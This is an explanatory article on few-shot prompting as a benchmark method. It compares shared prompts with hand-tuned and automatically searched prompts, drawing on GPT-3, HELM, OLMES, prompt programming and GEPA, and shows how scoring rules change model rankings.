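# Few-shot prompting as a common measure of language model capabilities, compared with tuned prompts

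## Prompts, examples and how a score is computed

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a language model a few solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete. The input text is called the prompt, and each solved example in it is a shot. The method needs no training and can be applied to almost any task that can be written as text, so researchers also use it to compare models. They give every model the same examples in the same layout and count the correct answers.

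Critics argue that scores from few-shot prompting underrate what models can do. Some would look for a better prompt for each task, and others would train the model on the task before testing it. Judging between these procedures requires knowing what a model does with a prompt and how evaluators turn its output into a score.

### What a language model does with a prompt

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The probability of a longer text is the product of these steps:

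P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. If the program always picks the most probable token, this is called greedy decoding. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token, mostly on web pages and books. Given a request, it is likely to produce whatever tends to follow similar words on a page, which may not be an answer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, might start on theories of physics such as relativity when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Leike explained that the model predicts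 how the words would continue on some arbitrary web page.

Solved examples narrow down which pattern the model should continue. LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, shows this well because nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is missing. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put several fill-in-the-blank examples before each passage, and GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4%. With a single example in the same layout, accuracy was 72.5%, lower than with none.

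Post-training changes the model itself so that it follows requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 on replies written by hired labelers. The labelers then ranked the resulting model's outputs, and the team trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce outputs that the second rated highly. Labelers preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Since 50% would mean parity, the few-shot examples closed less than half of the gap. Developers have since added training on problems with checkable answers, which produces models that write out long reasoning before answering. A post-trained model may therefore begin its reply with a polite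 phrase or reasoning, which matters a good deal for scoring.

### One task written as three prompts

Suppose the task is to say whether a short review is positive or negative. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved example:

```
Is the review positive or negative?

Review: I wanted to leave early, then forgot the time.
Sentiment:
```

A one-shot prompt contains one:

```
Is the review positive or negative?

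Review: The soup was cold and the waiter was rude.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I wanted to leave early, then forgot the time.
Sentiment:
```

And a five-shot prompt contains five:

```
Is the review positive or negative?

Review: The soup was cold and the waiter was rude.
Sentiment: negative

Review: Best concert I have been to in years.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The zip broke on the second day.
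Sentiment: negative

Review: My daughter has read it four times.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Worth every penny.
Sentiment: positive

Review: I wanted to leave early, then forgot the time.
Sentiment:
```

The template is everything that stays the same when the reviews change: the opening question, the words "Review:" and "Sentiment:", and the line breaks. The five reviews with their answers are the examples. "Positive" and "negative" are the answer words, and the last review, whose answer is left blank, is the test question.

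Whoever runs a few-shot test has to choose the examples, their format and the answer words. Brown and colleagues drew their examples at random from each task's training data and separated them by one or two line breaks, depending on the task. For yes-or-no tasks, they preferred meaningful answer words such as "True" and "False" to 0 and 1. With a shared few-shot prompt, the template, number of examples and scoring rule are the same for every model compared. A tuned prompt is chosen or improved for a particular task or model, by hand or by automatic search.

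### Two scoring rules

The five-shot prompt ends at "Sentiment:", and the evaluator then has to score the model's answer. One way is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers. If, for example, it assigns 0.012 to "positive" and 0.009 to "negative" (invented figures), the evaluator takes "positive" as the model's answer. "Positive" is the correct label here, so the item counts as solved.

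The other rule lets the model write and searches the output for an answer word. The two answer words have a combined probability of only 0.021, so the output is far more likely to start with something else. Greedy decoding might yield "The reviewer ended up enjoying it." A program that looks for "positive" or "negative" finds neither and records a failure, although the model, the prompt and the review are the same as before. A model can also fail under the first rule and pass under this one. If it reasons before it answers, it may give "negative" a slightly higher probability than "positive" at the first token and still write, two sentences later, that the sentiment is positive.

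Probability scoring has variants of its own. When an answer runs to several tokens, their probabilities multiply, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues mostly corrected for this by comparing the likelihood per token. On three datasets they instead divided by the answer's probability after a generic cue:

P(answer | question) / P(answer | "Answer:")

This lowers the score of phrases that are common in any context. The evaluator must also choose which string to score. In an example from *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), the correct candidate is "bottlenose dolphin" under one protocol and the label "(B)" under another.

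Comparing probabilities made sense for base models. As *Look at the Text* (2024) explains, early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that evaluators often could not interpret their free text, and ranking the options by probability avoided this problem. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of university-level mathematics questions, still uses this method because no answer gets lost in conversational text and the scores do not vary with random sampling.

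The first token of a post-trained model's reply is often a poor guide to its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. In one, the reply begins "I believe the answer is A", and the letter comes too late to count. In the other, it begins "A possible answer could be C", and the scorer mistakes the article "A" for the model's choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers in instruction-tuned models and found heavy disagreement.

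*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On one item Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave a probability of almost exactly 1 to "A", its answer to the quoted question, and about 5 × 10⁻¹² to the five numbers combined. When it could write freely, it produced "A" and then "50". A forecast can still be computed from the probabilities of the five numbers alone, but across three Qwen3 models such forecasts separated correct from incorrect readers no better than chance (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). When the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. In a second test by the same team, however, comparing the probabilities of "True"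 and "False" gave a usable ranking, with an AUC of 0.66, even though the two together held almost none of the probability on most items.

Scoring a model by matching its generated text can fail in different ways. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, scored one set of stored outputs from Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, on multiple-choice questions. The model got 0.3% when the output had to equal the correct letter and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with that letter. On another task, Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, produced only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were right, so its accuracy was 100% on the readable answers but 0.2% on all questions. After the team standardised the prompt and the way of reading answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

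Such losses can change how models rank. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B ranked above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with answers scored by fixed text patterns, but below it when people judged the same answers. A second language model acting as judge agreed with the people far better than the patterns did, though this adds another model to the measurement.

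Berriche and colleagues also ran both rules on eight open-weight models. Three of them on RedSage-Bench, a large set of cybersecurity questions:

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Matching generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% |

Gemma-4 ranks first of the eight models when scored by probabilities but seventh when scored by generated text, while Qwen3.6 goes from seventh to a tie for first. Llama-3.3 hardly moves. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects models differently, and subtracting a constant would not correct for it.

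The scoring rule can also change how base models rank. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) found OLMo-2-7B slightly ahead of Qwen-2.5-3B on MMLU when scored by likelihood, but behind it when both had to write out an answer. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) turned each question and its options into plain statements, instead of asking the question, and checked whether the true statement was the most probable one. Across 95 models, accuracy on this measure changed comparatively little with size, while accuracy on prompted questions rose steeply. The two rules probably do not measure quite the same thing, even when there are no formatting problems.

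### Chance level and held-out examples

A score means little unless it is compared with the score that guessing would get. With two answer words and an even split of reviews, guessing gets 50% on average, and with four options it gets 25%. If 60% of the reviews are positive, a model that always answers "positive" gets 60%, so that becomes the baseline. Guessing scores also vary by chance. On 100 evenly split reviews, their standard deviation is five percentage points, so a score of 57% is weak evidence of skill.

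Text matching has no such floor, because a model can write something that is not one of the options. Random guessing would score far above 0.3% on a multiple-choice test, so Primus-Merged's score suggests a problem with the form of its answers.

Held-out examples are labelled examples that are kept out of the prompt and used to choose or test it. Choosing and testing need separate sets. If a model does no better than guess under each of twenty templates, and all twenty are tried on the same 100 reviews, the best will score about 59% on average, by luck alone. On fresh reviews, that template would average 50%. Where a development set was available, Brown and colleagues used it to try a few values for the number of examples in the prompt, then ran the best value on the test set.

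### Changing the text, the vectors or the weights

Evaluators who want a better score from the same model can change the prompt's wording, its examples or their order. The model stays the same, and anyone can read what changed in the prompt.

Researchers can also train part of the input. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and all later computation uses these vectors. Researchers can therefore put extra vectors that correspond to no word in front of the prompt, and adjust them step by step on labelled examples until the right answers become more probable. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. The sequence of trained vectors is called a soft prompt. It can't be typed into a chat window, and training it requires access to the model's internals.

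Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Brown and colleagues write that, at the time, this usually meant training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a single task. Post-training also changes the weights, but is meant to shape general behaviour.

"Prompt tuning" has two common meanings. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses it for training soft prompts, as do surveys such as *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023). Many practitioners use it for rewording a prompt, or for having a program search for better wording. A claim that prompt tuning beats few-shot prompting may therefore refer to better wording or to trained soft prompts. From here on, "tuned prompt" always means text, "soft prompt" means a sequence of trained vectors, and "fine-tuning" means a change of weights.

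All of these are forms of elicitation, which is anything people do to get a model to show a capability, including sampling many answers or supplying tools. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI claimed that its post-training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts. Its reason was that this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. That makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because a small amount of training can still teach a narrow skill.

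Few-shot prompts can also interfere with measurement. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a test on spectral data from condensed matter physics, uses them so that scores depend less on the evaluator's skill at prompting. In preliminary runs, however, models sometimes copied answers from the examples instead of working out their own. The benchmark therefore had to ensure that a copied answer could never be correct.

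If a model scores 52% on the reviews with the five-shot prompt, it may be unable to tell praise from complaint, or it may be able to do so with a different prompt.

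## The case for one shared few-shot prompt

Few-shot prompting became a common way to test language models after OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020. Until then, the usual method was to fine-tune a model for each task. Brown and colleagues objected to this partly because fine-tuning could require thousands of labelled examples, which would have to be collected again for every new task. Such examples are hard to collect for many of the things people might want a model to do, such as correcting grammar, critiquing a short story or giving examples of an abstract concept.

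Brown and colleagues also warned that a large fine-tuned model could match people on a benchmark without being as good as them at the underlying task, because it can learn spurious correlations from a narrow dataset. These are patterns that predict the right label in that dataset but have little to do with the task. If most of the negative reviews in a training set are about restaurants, for example, a model might learn to treat any mention of food as a sign of a bad review, and it would still do well on test reviews from the same collection. A few-shot prompt makes this less likely because the model sees so little of the dataset.

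Their other argument was a comparison with people, who rarely need a large dataset to learn a language task. Someone asked whether a sentence describes something happy or sad can usually answer without examples, and one or two examples are often enough when the request is less clear. People can also mix tasks freely, for instance by doing a sum in the middle of a conversation. The team wanted language systems to have the same flexibility.

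Earlier attempts using prompting alone had performed poorly, with one scoring only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues suspected that larger models would benefit much more from a prompt, so they trained eight models of different sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest.

### Three settings and what GPT-3 scored in them

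The team tested the models with zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts. The few-shot prompts could include as many examples as fit in the context window, the longest text the model can process at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" keeps the one-shot setting separate because it resembles the way people often receive a task. Researchers who hire workers online to write or label data commonly show them one demonstration. Without an example, a task can be unfairly hard even for a person. Someone asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include. GPT-3 had a similar problem with news articles. Given only an opening sentence, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. With three earlier articles in the prompt, it reliably produced short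 news stories.

The examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. The table gives accuracy in percent on five tests. TriviaQA and WebQuestions consist of factual questions, Winogrande tests whether a model can identify the noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and RACE-h tests reading comprehension with questions from high-school English exams.

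| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| RACE-h | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents. Adding examples to the prompt nearly tripled its score on WebQuestions, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions or the expected style of answer were unlike its training data. The examples made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge. On RACE-h, GPT-3 stayed more than 40 points behind the best fine-tuned system, with or without examples.

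The team also ran SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, with 32 examples per task. GPT-3 averaged 71.8, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a much smaller model from Google, at 69.0. The best fine-tuned system had 89.0. When the team varied the number of examples, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per task to overtake BERT-Large, which had learned from 125,000. (They measured this on development data, so the comparison is only approximate.)

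GPT-3 did much worse on WiC than on the other seven tasks. WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, when guessing would get 50%, while BERT-Large scored 69.6%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings and formulations of the task, but none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at some other tasks that involve comparing two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another.

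The team tested GPT-3 on problems they had made up, which it had probably not seen in training. With few-shot prompts, it got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Memorization can't explain much of this, because when the team searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, they found only 17. In another task, GPT-3 had to recover a word after someone had inserted a random symbol or space between all its letters. It succeeded 8% of the time with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. It could almost never read a word spelled backwards, however many examples it saw.

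Few-shot performance also depended on model size. The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Brown and colleagues took this to suggest that larger models make better use of examples, but they left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training.

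The number of examples can also determine whether a model scores above or below people. The team collected 374 analogy questions of a kind once used in the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which the average applicant had scored 57%. GPT-3 scored 53.7% with no example, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with several. Brown and colleagues thought that one-shot prompts, and sometimes zero-shot prompts, gave the fairest comparison with people. This is debatable for an entrance exam, because many applicants will have seen plenty of examples while practising.

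The evaluation of GPT-3 was less uniform than later evaluations that used shared few-shot prompts. Some tasks included a written instruction along with the examples. The number of examples and the method for correcting answer probabilities also varied between datasets, and the team chose both partly by using development data. These adjustments were modest, but they used more labelled data than the prompts contained.

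### What the shared prompt holds fixed

The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, called few-shot prompts and similar methods "vastly unreliable measures of capability". Many of the people who wrote a base model's training text were ignorant or careless, so a wrong answer may be a good prediction of how a text continues, even if the model could give the right one. nost blamed GPT-3's poor WiC score on a bad prompt and thought the team had used the first reasonable wording that came to mind. This is a little unfair, since the team tried several wordings for WiC, but a few failed wordings are weak evidence that no good one exists.

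Even if most of this is true, a shared few-shot prompt is still appealing, largely because it is easy to write. To build the five-shot prompt for the film and restaurant reviews, an evaluator needs five labelled reviews and no theory of how the model processes prompts. The same procedure works for sums, French sentences and trivia. *CME-SpectrumBench* still used examples for this reason in 2026.

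Skill at writing prompts makes scores hard to compare. Under roughly the same procedure, GPT-3 got 80.2% on three-digit addition and 49.4% on WiC, which suggests that it was much better at addition. If a linguist had spent a month on the WiC prompt and raised the score to 75%, the new score would partly reflect the linguist's knowledge of English and experience with GPT-3. Nobody spent a month on the addition prompt, so the two scores would no longer measure the same thing. In an extreme case, a prompt might contain the solution to the problem the model was being tested on.

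nost, despite a low opinion of few-shot scores, raised a similar worry about the alternative. People who improve a prompt draw on what they know about language and about the task, and the thing under test is then a person and a machine together. They may also put more work into the prompts for a large new model than they ever put into those for a small old one. If the large model then scores higher, some of the difference may come from the extra attention. With a shared prompt, every model gets the same amount.

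A more contentious argument is that a capable model should not need a tuned prompt. If a task is easy to demonstrate, a few demonstrations should be enough, as they would be for a person. A model that can sort reviews only after someone finds an unusual wording for the prompt has a real shortcoming, at least for people who want to use it. This argument treats working out what the user wants as part of the ability to do the task. That is reasonable for many practical purposes, but less so for finding out what a base model has learned, since nobody trained it to work out what a user wants.

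Evaluators also can't always tell when a demonstration is good enough. GPT-3's score on LAMBADA fell with one example before rising with more, so an evaluator who stopped at one could have concluded that demonstrations didn't help. Brown and colleagues thought the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

The disagreement is easier to handle if we separate whether any prompt gets a model to do a task from how much work it takes to find that prompt. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B scores 52% with the same five examples, but after a week's work on the prompt for each, A scores 63% and B scores 70%. It is easier to get good results from A, but B can do more with a tuned prompt.

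A few-shot test compares models when the work put into prompting them is small and roughly equal, so it gives no upper limit on what any of them could do. Someone who only wants to show that a model can do a task should instead improve the prompt as much as possible. One good result is enough to show this, provided that the prompt did not supply the answer.

A shared prompt equalises the evaluator's effort, but it doesn't necessarily measure each model's capabilities equally well. The same five examples might make the task obvious to one model and confuse another, for example because the two models saw different layouts in training.

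### How the shared prompt became routine

By 2022 there were dozens of language models, and their published scores were hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) reviewed the datasets that developers had used to test more than 40 models. The original papers for Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common. Even where developers had used the same dataset, some reported accuracy after fine-tuning and others reported accuracy with a prompt.

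Liang and colleagues' benchmark, HELM, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, giving every model the same few-shot prompts, normally with five examples. They wanted to evaluate language models rather than systems built for one scenario, so they controlled how each model was adapted to the task. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios, counting tests under any conditions. HELM raised this to 96%, with all models tested under the same conditions.

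Liang and colleagues kept their prompts simple and generic, partly to encourage developers to build models that respond well to plain language and don't require "model-specific incantations". This is close to the argument that a capable model should not need specially worded prompts, but they framed it as a goal for future models.

Cost was probably another reason to use a shared prompt. The evaluation took 17.4 million queries, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours. Finding the best prompt for each pairing of the 30 models and 42 scenarios would require 1,260 separate searches.

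The uniform conditions made some new comparisons possible. Anthropic's model, with 52 billion parameters, ranked in the top three for accuracy, although the second-place model was ten times its size. Liang and colleagues suggested that the reason was its training on instructions, which most of the other models had not had.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) acknowledges that more elaborate methods than a shared few-shot prompt, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning or training a soft prompt, would certainly have produced higher scores and might have led to different conclusions. A model that did badly in HELM might also do well with another prompt. The ranking therefore applies to one set of conditions and could change under others.

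EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, made this kind of testing easy to repeat. Its Language Model Evaluation Harness is a software package with many datasets, each of which comes with a standard prompt format and usually a standard measure of accuracy, so users don't have to write their own prompts. According to *Catwalk* (2023), which presents a rival framework that builds on the harness, the harness concentrates on zero-shot and few-shot tests of models that, like GPT-3, generate text from left to right. *Catwalk* itself also covers other kinds of model and supports fine-tuning, so the harness's focus on prompts was a choice rather than a technical necessity.

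Common software did not lead to common scores, because people still used different settings. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, collected published results on ARC-Challenge, the same science test that GPT-3 had taken. Their sources included the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, and the documentation that Meta released with its Llama 3 models. Both used 25 examples. On the leaderboard, however, the evaluators compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, while Meta listed the options in the prompt and scored the letter. The last column gives the results under Gu and colleagues' own standard, which for these three models also meant scoring the letter:

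| Model | Leaderboard (25 examples, answer text) | Meta (25 examples, letter) | Gu and colleagues (5 examples, letter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 59.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 60.2% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | not given | 78.6% |

The three models looked equally good on the leaderboard, but Meta's figures put Llama3-8B eleven points ahead of Llama2-13B. Switching from 25 examples to a different set of five hardly changed the results. The way the questions were posed and scored made a far bigger difference, but a report that a model got 60% "with 25 examples" doesn't describe it.

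Gu and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Allen Institute for AI, responded with OLMES, a standard that specifies the whole procedure for ten multiple-choice tests. It fixes how to lay out the questions, down to the space before each answer letter, and how to correct probabilities for answer length. For each test, the team chose five examples by hand from the training data, checking their quality and spreading the correct answers over the options, since a prompt in which four of the five answers are "A" might push a model towards that letter. They used five examples to save computation and because earlier analyses had found little benefit from adding more.

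MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had already provided some evidence that a fixed prompt helps. It came with its own five examples, and most developers used them. Gu and colleagues note that MMLU results have been easier to reproduce than those of many other tests, though differences in layout still caused some discrepancies. Under OLMES, small changes to the wording or a different choice of examples had little effect on scores, as long as the changes stayed within the standard's recommendations.

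The standard is meant for base models, including ones still in training. Long before developers train a model to follow instructions, they need to know whether it is progressing, and at that stage examples are a practical way to specify the task. Gu and colleagues tested 15 such models. Averaged over the ten tests, Pythia-1B scored 49.0%, Llama3-8B 78.7%, Mistral-7B 79.1% and Llama3-70B 88.4%. These models are all old now, but they were given the same examples, so a reader can compare a small model with one seventy times its size.

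Even so, the team could not make one format work for every model. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored near chance when they had to pick a letter, but above chance when the evaluators compared the answer texts. The strongest models did better with letters. Llama3-70B got 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with answer texts. OLMo-7B-0424 picked up the letter format during training. It was at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had processed about 400 billion tokens, although its score on the answer texts had shown some knowledge of the material long before that.

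Gu and colleagues ran every model with both answer letters and answer texts, and counted the better result. With letters alone, the weaker models would have appeared to have no knowledge of science, and with answer texts alone, Llama3-70B would have appeared to make five times as many mistakes as it did with letters. Counting the better result lets the prompt vary from model to model, which a strictly shared prompt would not allow, but every model is tested with the same two formats and nobody has to search for a third.

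## The case for tuning the prompt to the task

How often GPT-3 sorted five whole numbers correctly depended heavily on the prompt. In a comment on nost's essay, janus, a pseudonymous writer whose blog the essay had praised, reported that GPT-3 sorted 28% of lists correctly with a plain-English description of the task and 50% with ten solved examples. It sorted 76% correctly with a prompt that had no examples and was written like Python documentation.

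Luck can't explain any of these scores, since five different numbers can be arranged in 120 ways and a random order would be right less than 1% of the time. An evaluator who had tried only the ten-example prompt might have underestimated GPT-3, reporting that it can sort half of such lists when the same weights got 76% with a better prompt. As janus pointed out, the better prompt contained no additional information about how to solve the task.

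janus mentioned the figures from this informal test in passing and didn't say how many lists it used. With 100 lists per prompt, the gap between 50% and 76% would be almost four standard errors, but with 20 it would be less than two. The pattern also seems to vary between models. In a later informal test with lists of ten numbers, davinci-002, a newer base model from OpenAI, again did worse with 32 examples (about 25%) than with a Python-style prompt (about 60%), but a plain description did about as well as the Python style (also about 60%).

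The meaning of the 76% is also unclear. nost replied that GPT-3 probably had no internal procedure for sorting. It had seen many programming tutorials that show a short list before and after sorting, and blending those memories would usually put a few small numbers in order. If so, GPT-3 could sort short lists in text that looked like a tutorial, but we shouldn't expect it to sort long lists or lists with unusual contents. janus also thought that GPT-3 had no central store of skills that every prompt could reach. On both readings, the 50% seems to reflect only how GPT-3 performed with one prompt.

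The general argument for tuning rests on an asymmetry. Students who know the material can fail an exam because they are ill or distracted, but hardly anyone who doesn't know it will ace the exam. nost, who used this comparison to defend tests that train the model, put it as "presence is easier to demonstrate than absence". The same reasoning applies to prompts. If a(p) is a model's accuracy on fresh questions with prompt p, then

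max a(p) ≥ a(five-shot prompt)

where the maximum is over all fair prompts, meaning prompts that don't give away the answers. Every score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and one fair prompt that works reliably on new questions outweighs a hundred that fail.

Tuning the prompt matters most to people who need to know the best a model can do. Suppose a developer wants to find out whether a model could help someone break into a company's network. An attacker would not stop after one attempt with five standard examples in the prompt, so a test that stops there would not measure how much the model could help them.

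### Rewriting by hand

The earliest way to tune a prompt was to rewrite it and check the output. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried to turn this into a method. They reasoned that because a base model only continues text, a prompt writer should look for text that people would naturally continue with the desired answer and that rules out other continuations.

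When a prompt said "Translate French to English:" and then gave a French sentence, GPT-3 often continued with more French. This was a reasonable guess, because a passage for translation can be longer than one sentence. A line break after the sentence makes an English continuation more likely. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps further, as does putting the French sentence in quotation marks. The most reliable fix is a layout that leaves little room for anything but a translation, such as "French:" before the sentence and "English:" on the line below.

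Another technique is to describe a situation that implies the desired behaviour. Reynolds and McDonell thought that presenting the text as a conversation between a teacher and a student would produce thorough, simple explanations and honest corrections more reliably than listing those requirements. One of their translation prompts introduced a "masterful French translator" who "flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

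They tested these prompts on Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models. The BLEU scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely a translation matches one by a person.

| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the GPT-3 paper | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Format from the GPT-3 paper | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
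| "French:" and "English:" | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt with just two language names and two colons, and no examples, scored more than five points higher than the original format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the new format made almost no difference, and adding one lowered the score. Reynolds and McDonell read the outputs and found that GPT-3 sometimes treated the single example as the start of a story that the next sentence should continue.

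Reynolds and McDonell say in their abstract that zero-shot prompts can significantly outperform few-shot prompts, which goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Using 64 examples with what were probably the same two models, Brown and colleagues had published scores of 36.4 and 38.3, and no prompt in the table reaches those. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples through OpenAI's service. They also got lower scores than Brown and colleagues with what should have been the same one-shot prompt, so something else may have changed. They write that most of GPT-3's worst zero-shot prompts were easy to improve in the same way, but they give figures only for translation, and only for one language pair.

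The result does show that a published zero-shot score could badly understate how well a model knew French. The GPT-3 paper reported 22.4 for the larger of the two models, and a trivial change to the prompt's layout raised the score to 33.3.

### Letting the model reason first

The prompt can change how much computation goes into an answer. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so if the first token has to be the answer, the model has only one pass to work it out. If the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps first, it can read each step when producing the next. Reynolds and McDonell compared this to giving someone scratch paper in an exam. They suspected that GPT-3 scored near chance on parts of MMLU partly because it had no room to write out its steps.

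There are two common ways to ask for such steps, and both go by the name of chain-of-thought prompting. One is to put worked reasoning into the examples:

```
Problem: A box holds 12 eggs. Three boxes are full and one is
half full. How many eggs are there?
Working: Three full boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 eggs. Half a box
holds 6. 36 + 6 = 42.
Answer: 42

Problem: A shelf holds 15 books. Two shelves are full and a third
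has 4 books on it. How many books are there?
Working:
```

The other way needs no examples. The prompt states the problem and adds a sentence such as "Let's think step by step." Reynolds and McDonell used a similar sentence in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", and credited earlier experiments posted on blogs and social media.

If the model gives its answer first, any reasoning that follows can only justify a choice it has already made. Putting the answer last avoids this, but the evaluator then has to find it in a text of unpredictable length. Reynolds and McDonell solved this by checking, after every token, the probability the model assigned to the words "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, they inserted the words and let the model finish the sentence.

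The paper's own examples show that writing out steps wasn't enough to get a correct answer. Asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x·x, GPT-3 split the problem into steps but answered 27 instead of 81. On an SAT analogy question, it wrote a sensible four-step plan but no answer. The paper presents these outputs as illustrations of the technique and doesn't measure whether accuracy improved.

Arithmetic from janus's comment on nost's essay helps explain why weak models might gain little from longer reasoning. Suppose a solution is 100 tokens long and any serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets each token acceptably right 90% of the time will complete the solution about 0.003% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The calculation is too simple, because mistakes aren't independent and some can be corrected, but it shows how a modest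 gain in reliability could turn a useless technique into a very effective one. janus reported that, in experiments with collaborators, larger models were dramatically better at solving maths problems in several steps, while their single-step accuracy had improved more gradually.

Chain-of-thought prompting was a striking example of elicitation, because it left the model's weights unchanged and a general request for reasoning gave the model no information about the particular problem. The technique is now largely obsolete, because models trained to reason before answering do much of this by default.

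### Searching for a prompt automatically

Rewriting prompts by hand takes a lot of time, which Reynolds and McDonell saw as the greatest limitation of their approach. They suggested that the language model could do some of the writing. A phrase like "This problem asks us to" leads the model to describe the problem, and the description then becomes part of the prompt.

Current methods go much further. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves prompts by trial and error, with a language model proposing the changes. It can tune a single prompt or a system of several, such as one that searches for documents, summarises them and then answers a question. The user supplies a simple starting prompt, a set of labelled examples and a way to score answers. The program splits the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on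 every example in the selection set. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool of those kept so far.
2. Run it on a few examples from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning and answers, along with any explanation of what went wrong, such as an error message from a failed program.
3. Show the prompt and this record to a language model, and ask it to work out what caused the failures and write a better prompt.
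4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If the average score hasn't improved, discard it.
5. If it has improved, add the new prompt to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.

When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set. The researchers then measure that prompt's accuracy on separate test questions.

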